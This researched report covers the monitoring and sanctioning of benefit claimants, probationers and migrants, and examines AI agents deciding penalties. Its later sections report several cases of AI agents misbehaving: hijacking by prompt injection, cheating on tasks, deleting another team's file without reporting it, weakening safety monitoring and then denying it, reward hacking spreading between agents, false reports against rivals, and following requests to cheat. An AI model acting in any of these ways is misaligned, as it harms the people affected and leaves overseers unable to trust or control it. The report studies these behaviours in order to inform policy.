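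The higher mark separates the two groups, but someone with a true score of 55, who deserves approval under the original standard, now has to spend $50 on appearances to get it. For someone with the same score who has neither a good internet connection nor anyone to advise them, each point might cost $25. Reaching 60 would cost that person $125, more than approval is worth, so the agency would turn away someone it meant to approve.

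Keeping the rule secret makes it harder to game, but people who don't know a rule can't follow it or show that the agency misapplied it. Where possible, it is better to score things that people can change only by doing what the program wants. If people can raise a score only by staying sober, the agency should welcome their attempts to raise it. These results are theoretical and don't show how much gaming any real benefit program would face.

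### Photographs of photographs in India

People have long gotten around digital checks in India's rural employment scheme, which guarantees paid manual work to rural households that ask for it. In 2022 the rural development ministry made local staff record attendance on an app, the National Mobile Monitoring System, by photographing workers at the start and end of each day.

Down To Earth's *Rural ministry backtracks on digital-first attendance system for MGNREGS workers* reports that the ministry wrote to the states on July 8, 2025, about at least seven kinds of misuse. People had uploaded old or unrelated pictures and used the same picture on several attendance rolls. The Wire's *Two Photos or No Pay* reported that some had photographed existing photographs. BOOM's *Digital Divide and Corruption* shows a picture of a bush, with no workers, that was used for three attendance rolls.

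The ministry ordered local officials to check every photograph by hand, using existing staff. It also planned to pay workers for only half a day if one of the two photographs was missing, and nothing if both were. This penalizes the wrong person, because site supervisors usually take the photographs. The ministry itself blamed field staff for skipping the afternoon ones. A woman who dug a ditch all day would lose half her wage if her supervisor didn't take the second photograph, and working harder wouldn't prevent it.

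A new law replaced the old scheme on July 1, 2026, and raised the guarantee from 100 days of work a year to 125. The problem continued despite face authentication, and by late August officials had found about 256,000 cases of duplicated face photographs in the state of Rajasthan, 205,000 of them in Jaisalmer district, according to webindia123's *Over 2 lakh cases of photo duplication detected in Rajasthan's Jaisalmer district* (2026).

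| Check | Reported way around it |
|---|---|
| A photograph of the workers | Old pictures, unrelated pictures and photographs of photographs |
| No attendance today without yesterday's afternoon photograph | Deleting the app and installing it again |
| Face authentication | Duplicated photographs |
| A phone within 50 meters of the site | Marking attendance from elsewhere |

Inspectors visited several villages in Jaisalmer and found no workers or completed work in most areas, although the scheme had paid money into bank accounts. A state official suspected that someone had copied the app to enter false data. The investigation was still open in August, so it's too early to say who was responsible. In October an opposition politician shared a media report about a cloned app that marked attendance in bulk from stored photographs, according to The New Indian Express' *Attacking poor's rights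 while invoking Lord Ram* (2026).

The ministry launched a version with stronger security that month, according to Odisha Diary's *Shri Shivraj Singh Chouhan Launches Enhanced NMMS App Version* (2026). It also plans to add AI-based verification, according to Andhrajyothy's *ఉపాధి హామీలో ఏఐ వెరిఫికేషన్‌* (2026). Concern about cloned apps continued in late November. Jagran's *VB G-Ram G में फर्जीवाड़े का नया तरीका* (2026) reported that officials in Rampur district, Uttar Pradesh, had found no cases but had increased monitoring of 113,000 registered workers.

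AI should be good at part of this job, since software can easily spot a bush or find the same face in thousands of pictures, while local staff with other work will miss a lot. But if a cloned app can send false data, people may respond to better image checks by sending more convincing images. The inspectors' visits gave much stronger evidence, and a few random visits each week might deter more fraud than another feature in the app.

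Stricter checks may also hurt honest workers more than determined cheats. People who have already cloned an app will probably look for a way around the next version. An honest crew with a broken phone or no signal may lose its pay.

### How enforcers improve their own figures

Agencies also have targets, and they can distort the record by changing whom they count. Suppose 70 of the 100 people in a program comply. If the agency removes 20 of the other 30 from its count, the compliance rate rises from 70% to 87.5% (70 of 80), even though nobody's behavior has changed. The 20 people may also have lost the program's help.

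If the 20 people were too ill to take part, removing them from the count makes the record more accurate. But the new rate would be 87.5% whatever the reason for removing them, so a funder has to ask who was removed and why. The choice of denominator can matter a lot even without any sign that clinics removed people to improve the rate. California's rate of clean tests, for example, falls by almost half if one counts every test that clients could have taken.

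American job training agencies are a documented case of deliberate gaming. Under the Job Training Partnership Act, a federal program that began in the 1980s, agencies could earn bonuses based partly on the share of trainees who had a job when the agency closed their files, and staff had some choice about when to close them. In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004), Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke found that agencies timed the closures to increase their bonuses, for example by keeping unemployed trainees' files open until a date when closing them would hurt the agency's results less.

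People made those decisions, but an AI agent with a compliance rate as its target could find the same shortcut. Courty and Marschke also found that the manipulation made the training less effective.

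## What does constant monitoring do to the people under it?

Monitoring can harm people even when the records are accurate and nobody has gamed them. It exposes their private lives, and often their families', to officials and companies, and the data may reach police, immigration officers or advertisers. Some people avoid hospitals or benefits so they can't be tracked, and some stop confiding in the officials who are supposed to help them. Officials, private contractors and fixed-rule devices run nearly all of these monitoring systems, although phone check-ins also use face recognition. Much of the evidence comes from charities and advocates who work with monitored people, so it shows how these harms happen better than how common they are.

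### At home with a tag or an app

People who wear electronic tags disagree about whether the tags help them. Nacro's *Enhancing the rehabilitative impact of electronic monitoring* (2025) reports a survey of 57 tagged people the British charity had supported. Twenty said the tag had helped them stay on track or make better decisions, 19 said it had not, and 14 were unsure. One person who had asked to keep the tag went back to crime the day after it came off. Others liked being able to prove where they had been. But some were too anxious about being sent back to prison to leave home at all.

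Monitoring also affects relatives. Women in Prison's *Does electronic monitoring (tagging) work for women?* (2026), a briefing from another British charity, describes the case of Beatrice, whose faulty monitoring box rang through the early hours for two months. She and her partner got up to film it ringing, as proof that she was at home. Another woman's family took time off work on Christmas Eve so they could eat together before her curfew.

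Relatives often get no say in whether someone is monitored at home. A probation inspectorate survey cited in the briefing found that in 63% of cases, staff had contacted nobody else at the address before recommending monitoring. Calling the household might also reveal danger. Women in Prison describes a woman whose abusive partner kidnapped her during her curfew hours. She was missing for several days, and the authorities then sent her back to prison for breaching the curfew.

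A phone app is easier to hide from neighbors than an ankle tag. Sharma (2025), in *My Release Came with Another Set of Shackles*, argues that an app or a discreet wearable could track people without the pain and stigma of an ankle tag. Because of that stigma, some British employers have withdrawn job offers after seeing a tag. But an app can show the supervising agency much more. According to CJTEC, an officer can ask for a "virtual home visit", in which the person films a walk through the home, including the contents of drawers, cabinets and the refrigerator. The inspection therefore also covers anyone who shares the home.

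US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses an app called SmartLINK to check people's faces and track their location while their immigration cases continue. About 160,000 people had to use it in March 2025. Owens, Eiger and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding experiences with compulsory immigration surveillance in the U.S.*, interviewed nine lawyers and community organizers who had supported thousands of migrants. One client lost a place to live because undocumented housemates feared that ICE would come to the door. Others stayed away from friends and family to avoid putting them at risk. Official documents contradict one another about when the app collects location data, so even the advocates could not tell people what it was recording.

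These accounts are second-hand and come from critics of the program. The researchers decided against interviewing migrants because of reports that ICE had targeted people who criticized it publicly. That was a sensible precaution, but the study probably missed people who were content with the app as a result.

### Where the data goes

*Pains of privacy* (Kirk-Werner, 2024) lists home searches, monitored communications and long-term data storage among the ways GPS tagging takes away a person's autonomy. Agencies and companies that had no part in collecting the stored data may also seek access to it.

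One tagging scheme in England and Wales openly shares location data with the police. The Ministry of Justice's *Process evaluations of the acquisitive crime electronic monitoring project* describes compulsory GPS tags for certain people leaving prison, for up to 12 months. Staff compare the wearers' movements with the locations of recent burglaries, robberies and thefts, and pass any matches to the police, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *GPS tags cut reoffending rates of criminals by 20%* (2025). This can help solve a crime or clear a suspect, but a match shows only that the tag was nearby, so someone who lives above a shop will match every burglary there that happens during their curfew.

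Health companies have shared data they had promised to keep private. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Monument, an online alcohol treatment service that had told users their information was "100% confidential". According to the complaint, Monument's website sent users' email addresses to advertising platforms such as Meta, with labels such as "Paid: Weekly Therapy". This affected as many as 84,000 people. A separate FTC complaint alleged that Cerebral, a mental health service, had passed on sensitive information about nearly 3.2 million people, including some prescription histories. BetterHelp, an online counseling company, paid $7.8 million after the FTC accused it of sharing answers to health questionnaires with Facebook and others.

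All three companies settled. None of them paid patients for clean drug tests, but an app that does holds even more sensitive data, including test results and videos of patients taking the tests. Patients considering such an app have good reason to ask who else receives their data.

Insurers might also buy monitoring data. The FTC accused General Motors of collecting and selling location and driving behavior data from millions of vehicles without proper consent, and noted that such data can affect insurance rates. The settlement bans the company from giving this data to consumer reporting agencies for five years.

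In the largest recent case, the federal government signed an agreement in July 2025 giving ICE access to Medicaid records. It used to assure applicants that it would not use their information for immigration enforcement, according to KFF's *Potential Implications of the New Medicaid Data Sharing Agreement* (2026). In December 2025 a federal judge limited the sharing in 22 states to basic details, such as addresses, of people who were not lawfully in the country.

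Officials broke that limit the next month. NHPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) reported that they sent ICE a file on millions of people, including many who were in the country legally, and that ICE shared it with the software company Palantir. Palantir runs an app that shows ICE agents the addresses of people they may want to deport. Fortune's *ICE allegedly uses Palantir tool tracking Medicaid data* (2026) reported that the app also gives a "confidence score" for a person's current address.

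A court can order data deleted, but it can do little about copies that nobody can find. ICE was supposed to delete the file Medicaid officials had sent it, but after they accidentally sent it again in July 2026, a search found that half a dozen ICE users still had the January copy. ICE said it had not used the second copy for enforcement, and Palantir said it had purged the data, but an ICE official admitted that the agency could not be sure it had found every version. Monument had also tracked its data so poorly that it did not know exactly how many users were affected.

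On September 3, the judge narrowed ICE's access to Medicaid data again, barring the agency from data on immigrants with valid visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. In a separate case, a New York judge refused to stop HHS from sharing aid recipients' information with the Department of Homeland Security, according to Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*.

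Medicaid's new work requirement will make these records more revealing, because people in drug treatment are exempt and the state has to know about the treatment to apply the exemption. The December order bars ICE from receiving health information from the 22 states but does not cover the other states.

### When one failure brings penalties elsewhere

China's social credit system is the best-known example of conduct in one area bringing penalties in another. The name covers government records on companies, several blacklists and some local point schemes. There is no single national score for every citizen, though foreign reports have often described one.

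China's courts run the blacklist that matters most to individuals. Since 2013 the Supreme People's Court has published the names of people who a court believes could obey a judgment but refuse to, usually by not paying a debt. Until they comply, they generally can't buy plane or high-speed rail tickets or send their children to expensive private schools. Local schemes have been milder. In the city of Rongcheng, residents started with 1,000 points, lost some for offenses such as traffic violations and gained some for good deeds such as volunteering. Officials recorded much of this by hand, and high scorers got modest perks. In late 2020 the central government told agencies that penalties needed a legal basis.

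American states, like China, use penalties of this kind. They can suspend a parent's driver's license over unpaid child support, and the parent may then lose the job that would have paid the support. Such penalties give people a strong reason to comply, but they also make errors more harmful. Someone whom a court wrongly lists as a defaulter not only loses the original dispute but also can't travel. The EU has banned some forms of social scoring by AI.

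### People who stay away

The clearest evidence of people avoiding services comes from immigrants in the United States. In a 2025 survey by KFF and the *New York Times*, 14% of immigrant adults said they or a family member had avoided medical care since January because of immigration concerns. The share was 48% among those who were probably undocumented. About half of immigrant adults worried that health officials or providers might share their information with immigration agencies.

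The survey can't show how much of this the data sharing caused. It took place before the government gave formal notice of the policy in November 2025, and immigration raids alone could frighten people away from hospitals. Researchers could learn more by comparing Medicaid enrollment among immigrant families in the 22 protected states with enrollment elsewhere, though many families may not know which rules apply to them. Lawful immigrants and the citizen children of immigrants are often eligible for coverage, but they too could go without it if they have a relative whom ICE could find at the same address.

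People on electronic tags can fear that a hospital visit will count as a violation. Several women told Women in Prison that they were anxious about going to hospital in an emergency. One of them, Sandra, who has a serious breathing problem, said probation sent her back to prison because a hospital had discharged her too late to get home for her curfew. An advocate in the SmartLINK study worried that parents might hesitate to take a sick child to a hospital outside their permitted area, but did not describe a case of this happening.

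People also give up ordinary activities. Karen, another woman in the briefing, turned down a family trip to the beach because traffic might have made her late for her curfew. When small delays carry a severe penalty, a curfew meant to keep people at home in the evening can keep them there for much of the day.

### Helpers who also report failures

A caseworker who can send someone back to prison may never hear about that person's problems. Eden, a protester on release from prison, told Women in Prison that she had asked her probation officer what counted as a "gathering" under her release conditions. She said probation responded by raising her risk level from medium to high, then put her on a curfew and a GPS tag. She had hoped for help finding a job, but now says she will volunteer no information. Probation may remember the episode differently, but an officer who knows less about Eden is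 less able to help her or notice a real risk.

The "case specialists" at ICE's contractor have a similar double role. ICE says they provide case management, including referrals for food and housing. The advocates Owens and colleagues interviewed compared them to probation officers and said some had threatened people with detention or an ankle monitor. Australian employment providers also both help job seekers and record their failures. That may be one reason so many job seekers didn't mention an important problem until Services Australia interviewed them.

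Monitoring does not always spoil people's relationships with those who supervise or treat them. Karen's probation officer made a formal complaint after the tagging company's staff shouted at her, and Beatrice's officer agreed to change her curfew so that she could attend morning lectures, although the change took months. In the methamphetamine program that Chang and colleagues studied, 11 of 13 clinicians thought that testing and rewards by phone had helped their relationships with patients. One found it useful to have a patient come in and talk about how the program was going. Some patients valued the tests because they could show the results to their families.

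The stakes probably explain much of the difference. The company's staff checked the drug tests instead of the clinicians, and a patient who failed one lost a small payment. A patient could admit to a relapse without asking the clinician to overlook it. These interviews did not compare different arrangements, but they give good reason not to have the same person both help and penalize.

### Agreeing under pressure

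Most people interviewed for PRS's *A Perspective Of People On Probation* (2022) had not known what electronic monitoring was before they went to court, unless they had seen someone else go through it. Without that knowledge, they could hardly compare an electronic tag with the alternatives. Better information would help, but it would not remove the pressure.

How much a person's agreement to monitoring means depends on what happens if they refuse. In the Baltimore trial of a reward app, all the patients are starting methadone whether or not they get the app, so the app's main added benefit is the reward. A job seeker who refuses to report loses an income. A migrant who refuses to comply with SmartLINK can be detained. One advocate described a person who had a panic attack and still had to accept an ankle monitor. Others said officials demanded passports in exchange for removing a monitor,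 and sometimes kept the passport without removing the monitor.

A choice between prison and an electronic tag can still be worth having, even if it is forced. Beatrice found life on a tag frightening and isolating but thought it was "no doubt a better alternative to prison". Some women in Revolving Doors' *A closer look at electronic monitoring and women* were grateful to stay with their families, while to others a tag felt like an abusive partner's control. Eden knew a woman who told a court that she would rather go to prison than wear a tag again. Offering the choice respects these differences better than imposing prison or a tag on everybody.

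Prisoners who choose a tag over a cell don't necessarily think every condition attached to the tag is fair. Most would probably take the tag even if the contract let the supplier sell their location to advertisers, because they want to leave prison. An agency therefore needs to justify each condition separately. Medicaid applicants had even less chance to consent to ICE's use of their data, because the government changed the rules after they had enrolled.

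Nottinghamshire's police have offered voluntary GPS tags since 2023 to people under their supervision program for offenders, according to Nacro. People's agreement to wear a tag is much more convincing if they can refuse or remove it without a penalty. A voluntary program would also let the person who wanted to stay on the tag keep it.

### Who gets monitored

Differences in offending partly explain who gets monitored. Men made up 92% of the people with tagging orders in England and Wales in 2024, and courts convict and imprison far more men than women. Financial need explains some of it too, because only people who claim benefits have to prove that they are looking for work. Someone with enough savings can spend six months between jobs without reporting to anyone.

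Governments also choose whom to monitor and whether to try alternatives. The British government plans to tag up to 22,000 more people a year, and people under intensive supervision after prison will wear a tag by default. Women in Prison asks why this should include a woman convicted of fraud whose whereabouts have no bearing on her offense. In the United States, ICE says that 95% of people under electronic monitoring attended their final hearings, compared with 83% of migrants in general. But Owens and colleagues point out that 96% of migrants with lawyers attended all their hearings. People with lawyers may have stronger cases and more reason to turn up, so the figures don't prove that providing lawyers would work as well as monitoring, but they do show that a government could try something other than an app.

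The design of the equipment can also decide who suffers most, even among people who behave the same way. Gaie Delap, a climate protester in her late seventies, could not wear an ankle tag because she had once had a deep vein thrombosis. The contractor could not find a wrist tag small enough, so the authorities sent her back to prison for 42 days. Another woman was homeless and had nowhere to charge her tag. When the battery ran out, a judge rejected her explanation and she went back to prison.

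The effect of race is harder to judge because the government publishes no figures on tagging by ethnic group, according to the criminologist Anthea Hucklesby. In one London program, officials were 87% more likely to select Black people for monitoring than white people. That figure alone doesn't show how much of the gap came from differences in offending, the eligibility rules or officials' decisions. The question will matter more because the Ministry of Justice plans to use AI to assess offenders' risk and supervise dangerous people more closely. As with the model that selects Universal Credit claims for review, the AI could rate a group as riskier partly because officials had watched it more closely.

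## What changes when an AI agent decides whom to reward or penalize?

Australian officials rejected about 4,900 reported failures after talking to job seekers in the Penalty Zone, but those people's payments had already stopped. An AI agent could phone Leah, the invented carer, within minutes of her missed appointment and ask what had happened without stopping her payment. It could do this for everyone, at any hour and in the language each person speaks best. The programs described so far leave penalties to people or fixed rules, so the evidence on agents comes from laboratory experiments, simulations and tests of other kinds of work.

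Cost is a weaker argument for the agent than it seems, because Australia could have afforded to have people make these calls. A half-hour call before each of the roughly 1.37 million suspensions in 2023–24 would have taken about 690,000 hours, a year's work for roughly 430 people. If each person cost A$120,000 a year, the total would be about A$52 million, or 4% of what the government spent on the program in 2024–25. But a government that won't hire 430 people might still pay for software that does the work for less and could call the same morning.

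People may also tell a computer things they would hide from an official. In *It's Only a Computer*, by Gale Lucas and colleagues (2014), people answered personal questions from an animated interviewer on a screen. Those who thought a computer controlled it were less afraid of disclosing things than those who thought a person did. Leah, who kept quiet about her father out of embarrassment, might therefore have found it easier to tell a computer. But the animated interviewer had no power over anyone. An agent that can stop a payment gives people the same reason to keep quiet that Eden, the protester on release from prison, had with her probation officer.

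### Compared with a rule and an official

| | Fixed rule | Official | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | None beyond what the rule-writers foresaw | Wide, but it varies between offices | Wide, but it depends on training and instructions |
| Hearing an excuse | Only if a rule covers it | Yes, with enough time to ask | Yes, at any hour |
| Scale | Every recorded failure | Some recorded failures | Every recorded failure, and others it finds by searching |
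| Shared errors | The same mistake in every case | Different mistakes by different people | The same mistake wherever agencies use the model |
| Refusing an unlawful order | Never | Sometimes | Depends on the model and the wording of the order |

An agent can look for failures that nobody had time to look for before. A work coach with a full caseload won't reread two years of a claimant's messages for a hint of undeclared work, but an agent could read every claimant's messages overnight. Some of what it found would be real, but searching mostly compliant people also produces many false flags, as in the worked example of a 2% error rate.

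An error is harder to notice when the same model makes it in every case. Suppose 200 officials handle 10,000 carers' cases, 50 each, and four of the officials misapply a new exemption. They get 200 cases wrong, but a carer who appeals will probably reach one of the other 196 officials. If one model handles all 10,000 cases and has a 2% chance of misapplying the exemption throughout, the expected number of errors is still 200, but there is a 98% chance of none and a 2% chance of 10,000. If the same model also decides the appeals, it will probably reject them because of the same error.

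An agency could correct the model in an afternoon, while retraining officials takes months. But someone has to notice the mistake first, which is harder when every carer gets the same wrong answer, because it looks like policy. This is partly why Australia's software went on cancelling payments unlawfully for more than two years. Kolt suggests that legal doctrine could also become more centralized and brittle as AI agents do more of the interpreting.

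### Language models as judges

Researchers have mostly tested language models on invented court cases, which resemble a disciplinary hearing more than a benefit decision. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had given to US federal judges. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant was and whether precedent favored the defendant. The model followed precedent regardless of sympathy, whereas the judges had responded to sympathy but not to precedent. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 a dispute over which state's law applied to an accident. It reached the legally correct answer every time, while judges did so about half the time.

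This consistency would help a job seeker whose case goes to a tired or hostile official. It would help less at Australia's third penalty, where officials have been expected by law since 2022 to consider the person's circumstances. Posner and Saran's instructions failed to make GPT-4o behave more like the human judges. An agent like this might correctly find that Leah had no reasonable excuse but give too little weight to her night awake with her father.

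The models look less consistent when the question is reworded but the facts stay the same. Jonathan Choi (2025), in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, asked models to interpret legal language and found that the answers depended heavily on the phrasing of the question and the choice of model. An agency that chooses both has a lot of control over the results, perhaps without realizing it. An agent asked whether there is any reason to stop Leah's payment may answer differently from one asked whether there is any reason to continue it, and the agency would ask the same question in every case.

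An AI agent's decisions can also depend on a person's dialect. In *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions about People Based on Their Dialect*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) asked several models to decide invented criminal trials in which the only evidence was a short text by the defendant. The models convicted about 69% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62% when it was in standard American English, although the prompts never mentioned race. Removing names from the file would not prevent this, because an agent that receives excuses by phone or text always encounters the person's dialect.

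Studies of names have found bias in different directions. In *What's in a Name?* (2024), Alejandro Salinas, Amit Haim and Julian Nyarko asked models for advice about named people, for example in a negotiation over a car, and names associated with Black women got the worst results. But *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), by Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic, found that the company's Claude 2 model tended to favor women and people who were not white, and to disfavor older people. These models are several generations old, and newer ones may do better, but the conflicting results mean that an agency can't use tests on a different model to judge whether its own is fair or whom it disadvantages.

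Human officials can be biased too. In *Deciding to Discipline* (2009), Sanford Schram and colleagues asked welfare case managers in Florida whether they would sanction a fictional client. A record of an earlier sanction made them more likely to recommend another if the client's name suggested she was Black, but not if it suggested she was white. A model is easier to test for this kind of bias because a tester can give it the same plea 1,000 times with only the name changed, which nobody can do with a case manager.

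A dishonest plea could also take control of the agent. In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions to the model in ordinary-looking content, such as a doctor's letter that a claimant uploads as evidence. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) reported that in tests by Gray Swan, an AI safety company, 15 such attacks took over Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time. The tests did not use benefit claims, but an agency whose agent reads claimants' documents would face the same kind of attack. Organized fraudsters would be best placed to use it because they can test many versions of a letter.

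### Fitting the reward to the person

California pays every patient on the same schedule. A learning system could try to estimate how much each patient needs. Suppose 100 patients are due a test, and 50 would stay off stimulants for $5 while the other 50 need $20. Offering everyone $20 would cost $2,000, while offering each person just enough would cost $1,250.

The saving disappears if patients find out how the system works. Someone who would have stayed clean for $5 can fail a few tests until the software raises the offer to $20, so the system would be paying patients to relapse or pretend to. Even if no one gamed it, the system would pay least to the patients who were trying hardest, and a patient who learned that a friend was getting bigger gift cards could fairly object.

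Learning systems tested in trials have mostly tailored messages or goals, not money. Julie Lauffenburger and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Using Reinforcement Learning to Personalize Communication on Medication Adherence*, studied 60 people with diabetes. Software chose text messages for half of them based on how each person had responded to earlier ones. This group's adherence, measured by electronic pill bottles, was 13.6 percentage points higher than the other half's, though the true gain could be under two points. The other half received no messages, so the trial can't separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of being texted.

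Mo Zhou and colleagues (2018) made a better comparison in *Evaluating Machine Learning–Based Automated Personalized Daily Step Goals Delivered Through a Mobile Phone App*. They gave 64 university employees either a fixed goal of 10,000 steps a day or a goal that software adjusted to their recent walking. Both groups were walking less after ten weeks, but the drop was about 960 steps a day smaller with the adjusted goals. A benefit agency could set realistic duties in the same way, which would probably help Leah more than a better-timed reminder.

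The best evidence on personalizing financial rewards comes from letting people choose their own. In *Mechanism Design for Personalized Policy*, Rebecca Dizon-Ross and Ariel Zucker (2025) ran an experiment with 6,800 adults in India who had diabetes or high blood pressure. Some could choose from a menu of payment contracts for walking, designed so that people would do best by picking the one that suited them. The menu increased the effect of the payments on exercise by 80% compared with a single contract for everyone, at only slightly higher cost. The experiment did not use a learning system, and participants knew what they were choosing.

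Tailoring becomes manipulation when it influences people in a hidden way by exploiting their weaknesses, according to the definition in *Online Manipulation* (Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, 2019). Adjusting a step goal isn't manipulation by this definition, since people can see the goal and understand why it changed. But an agent might learn that one patient agrees to anything after midnight, or that messages mentioning a daughter in foster care get the fastest replies. It could use both facts without being told to, simply by repeating what had worked.

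A practical test is whether the method would still work if the agency explained it to the person. The patient with the daughter in care might be furious if told. It would be a mistake to rely on the model to avoid manipulating people. Gray Swan also tests models for dark patterns, which are manipulative tactics toward users, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen had a rate of 30.7% in November 2026. Regulators should ask early about manipulation in products like PARCA, the probation platform that sends people rewards and guidance.

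### How an agent could raise its own score

Suppose a probation agency lets an AI agent run phone check-ins for 100 people with a 7 p.m. curfew and tells it to raise recorded compliance. On an average evening, 20 of them get home late, but all except one are home by midnight. If the agent checks at 7:00, it records 80% compliance. If it checks at midnight, it records 99%, even though nobody has changed their behavior. An agent told to find more violations could instead check each person when they are most likely to still be out after curfew.

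An AI agent judged by its compliance rate has no incentive to choose a decision that helps Leah over one that only improves the figures. Removing appointments she can't realistically attend would help her and raise recorded compliance. Excusing her every week without asking why would also raise it, but wouldn't help her. Pressing her until she gives up her claim would remove her failures from the figures just as effectively.

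Current agents take shortcuts on other kinds of work, some models far more often than others. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Across 20 models, the rate ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one run in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

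These rates are averages over 25 scenarios, so a model with a low rate may still cheat often in one of them. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, about the same as the 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. An agency would need to know whether its own task resembled the one where the model cheats. The margins of error are also wide, from 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

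Measured rates can also be too low, because they leave out cheating that nobody notices. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to search the records of cybersecurity tests for cheating, defined as going outside the permitted scope or doing something the rules prohibited. Nobody had prompted the tested models to cheat. AISI treats its results as lower bounds, since the monitor may have missed some cases.

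An agent may also break a rule because it takes an ordinary instruction too far. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents later denied doing this, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI thought the agents might have been too persistent but had no satisfying explanation. The cases arose during internal coding tasks, and OpenAI did not consider them its most severe, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). Benefit offices often give similar instructions. A manager who tells an agent to clear the backlog of missed appointments by Friday expects it to call people, but the agent could also clear the backlog by rejecting every excuse.

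Cheating can spread from one AI agent to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see what teammates had done. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Rejection did little to prevent cheating, since 34% of agents still cheated after seeing an AI reviewer reject a cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

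An office of agents that share case notes would have a similar structure. If one agent discovered it could close difficult cases by booking appointments people couldn't reach, a note condemning the practice might teach it to the others. The agency would do better to remove the example from the shared notes and prevent agents from booking such appointments.

None of these tests involved penalizing people. The agents wrote code, managed files or worked on other set tasks, and they might be more or less careful if someone's rent were at stake. The differences between models still apply, and they are so large that "an AI agent" is too vague a description of what an agency is buying.

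### Sanctions among AI agents

Two research teams simulated sanctions in 2026, using AI agents as both enforcers and subjects. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) put agents into three invented settings, where they marketed products on social media, competed as chatbots or fished a shared lake. Half the agents were prone to break the rules because the researchers had either trained them on unrelated bad material, such as harmful medical advice, or prompted them to win at all costs. Any agent could report another, and a report removed its target at once.

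In the marketing and chatbot settings, where removing any competitor helped, agents trained on bad material filed many false reports against their rivals, and well-behaved agents were removed nearly as fast as the others. In the fishing setting, their reports were mostly accurate because an agent that overfished threatened the rest. Ye and Steinhardt then tracked how reliable each agent's reports had been and increased the penalties for repeated false ones. Their best version wrongly removed about half as many well-behaved agents while catching the same share of rule-breakers.

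In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) simulated a town whose residents all ran on versions of Grok, xAI's language model. The residents could talk, work and vote, but also steal, punch each other and burn down buildings. Punishing them did not change what they did next. In one study, the typical gap between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time, and some offenders targeted the agents that had reported them. Crimes fell to zero when software blocked them before they happened.

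The result is weak evidence against sanctions, even for agents. One agent, whose prompt cast it as an offender, committed at least 86% of the crimes in that study and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. All the agents used the same family of models. The three researchers also helped design the blocking software, although they registered their plans in advance and published every run.

Neither simulation is strong evidence of how people would respond. An agent removed from a game doesn't have to pay for food or rent. Hyland-Wood and colleagues note that language model agents don't fear punishment, may not remember it and act on a prompt instead of their own interests. Someone who loses a week's income will remember it, and may look for work, borrow money or get ill. Evidence on how people respond has to come from people, as it did in Switzerland and Hawaii.

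The simulations are more useful for understanding why it matters who controls the record. In one of the town studies, three organizations each had their own agents, and one organization ran the system that checked complaints. When that organization cheated, its system upheld all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents and none of the 42 complaints against its own agents. Australian providers record job seekers' failures under rules that also affect the providers' ratings. A provider's agent could resolve doubtful cases in the provider's favor even without bad intentions, and the job seeker would be protected only if someone else had access to the facts.

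### Asking a machine to cheat

Putting an agent in charge may also change what its managers are willing to ask for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a simple game, in research published in *Nature*. Participants watched ten die rolls in private and reported each result, earning one cent for a one and up to six cents for a six. About 95% were honest when they did the reporting themselves. Others passed the job to software, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it:

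| How the participant instructed the software | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Wrote the exact number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train it on | About 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

The dial worked because it let people get the result without asking for it. A minister would direct an agent in much the same way. Few ministers would sign an instruction to cancel the payments of people with valid excuses, but many might ask an agent to reduce payments to people who break the rules, and then not look closely at how it made the savings.

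In a further experiment, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, and either another person or GPT-4 carried them out. Both nearly always followed honest instructions. Some participants asked for outright cheating, with requests such as "please cheat for the maximum". People followed 42% of these requests and GPT-4 followed 93%, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research. The people who refused gave up a bonus.

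AI models were still more likely than people to obey requests to cheat when cheating took money from a charity. In a second game, participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare their earnings, 35% of which went to the Red Cross as a tax. People obeyed 26% of the requests to declare nothing, while GPT-4 obeyed 61%. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 also mostly complied.

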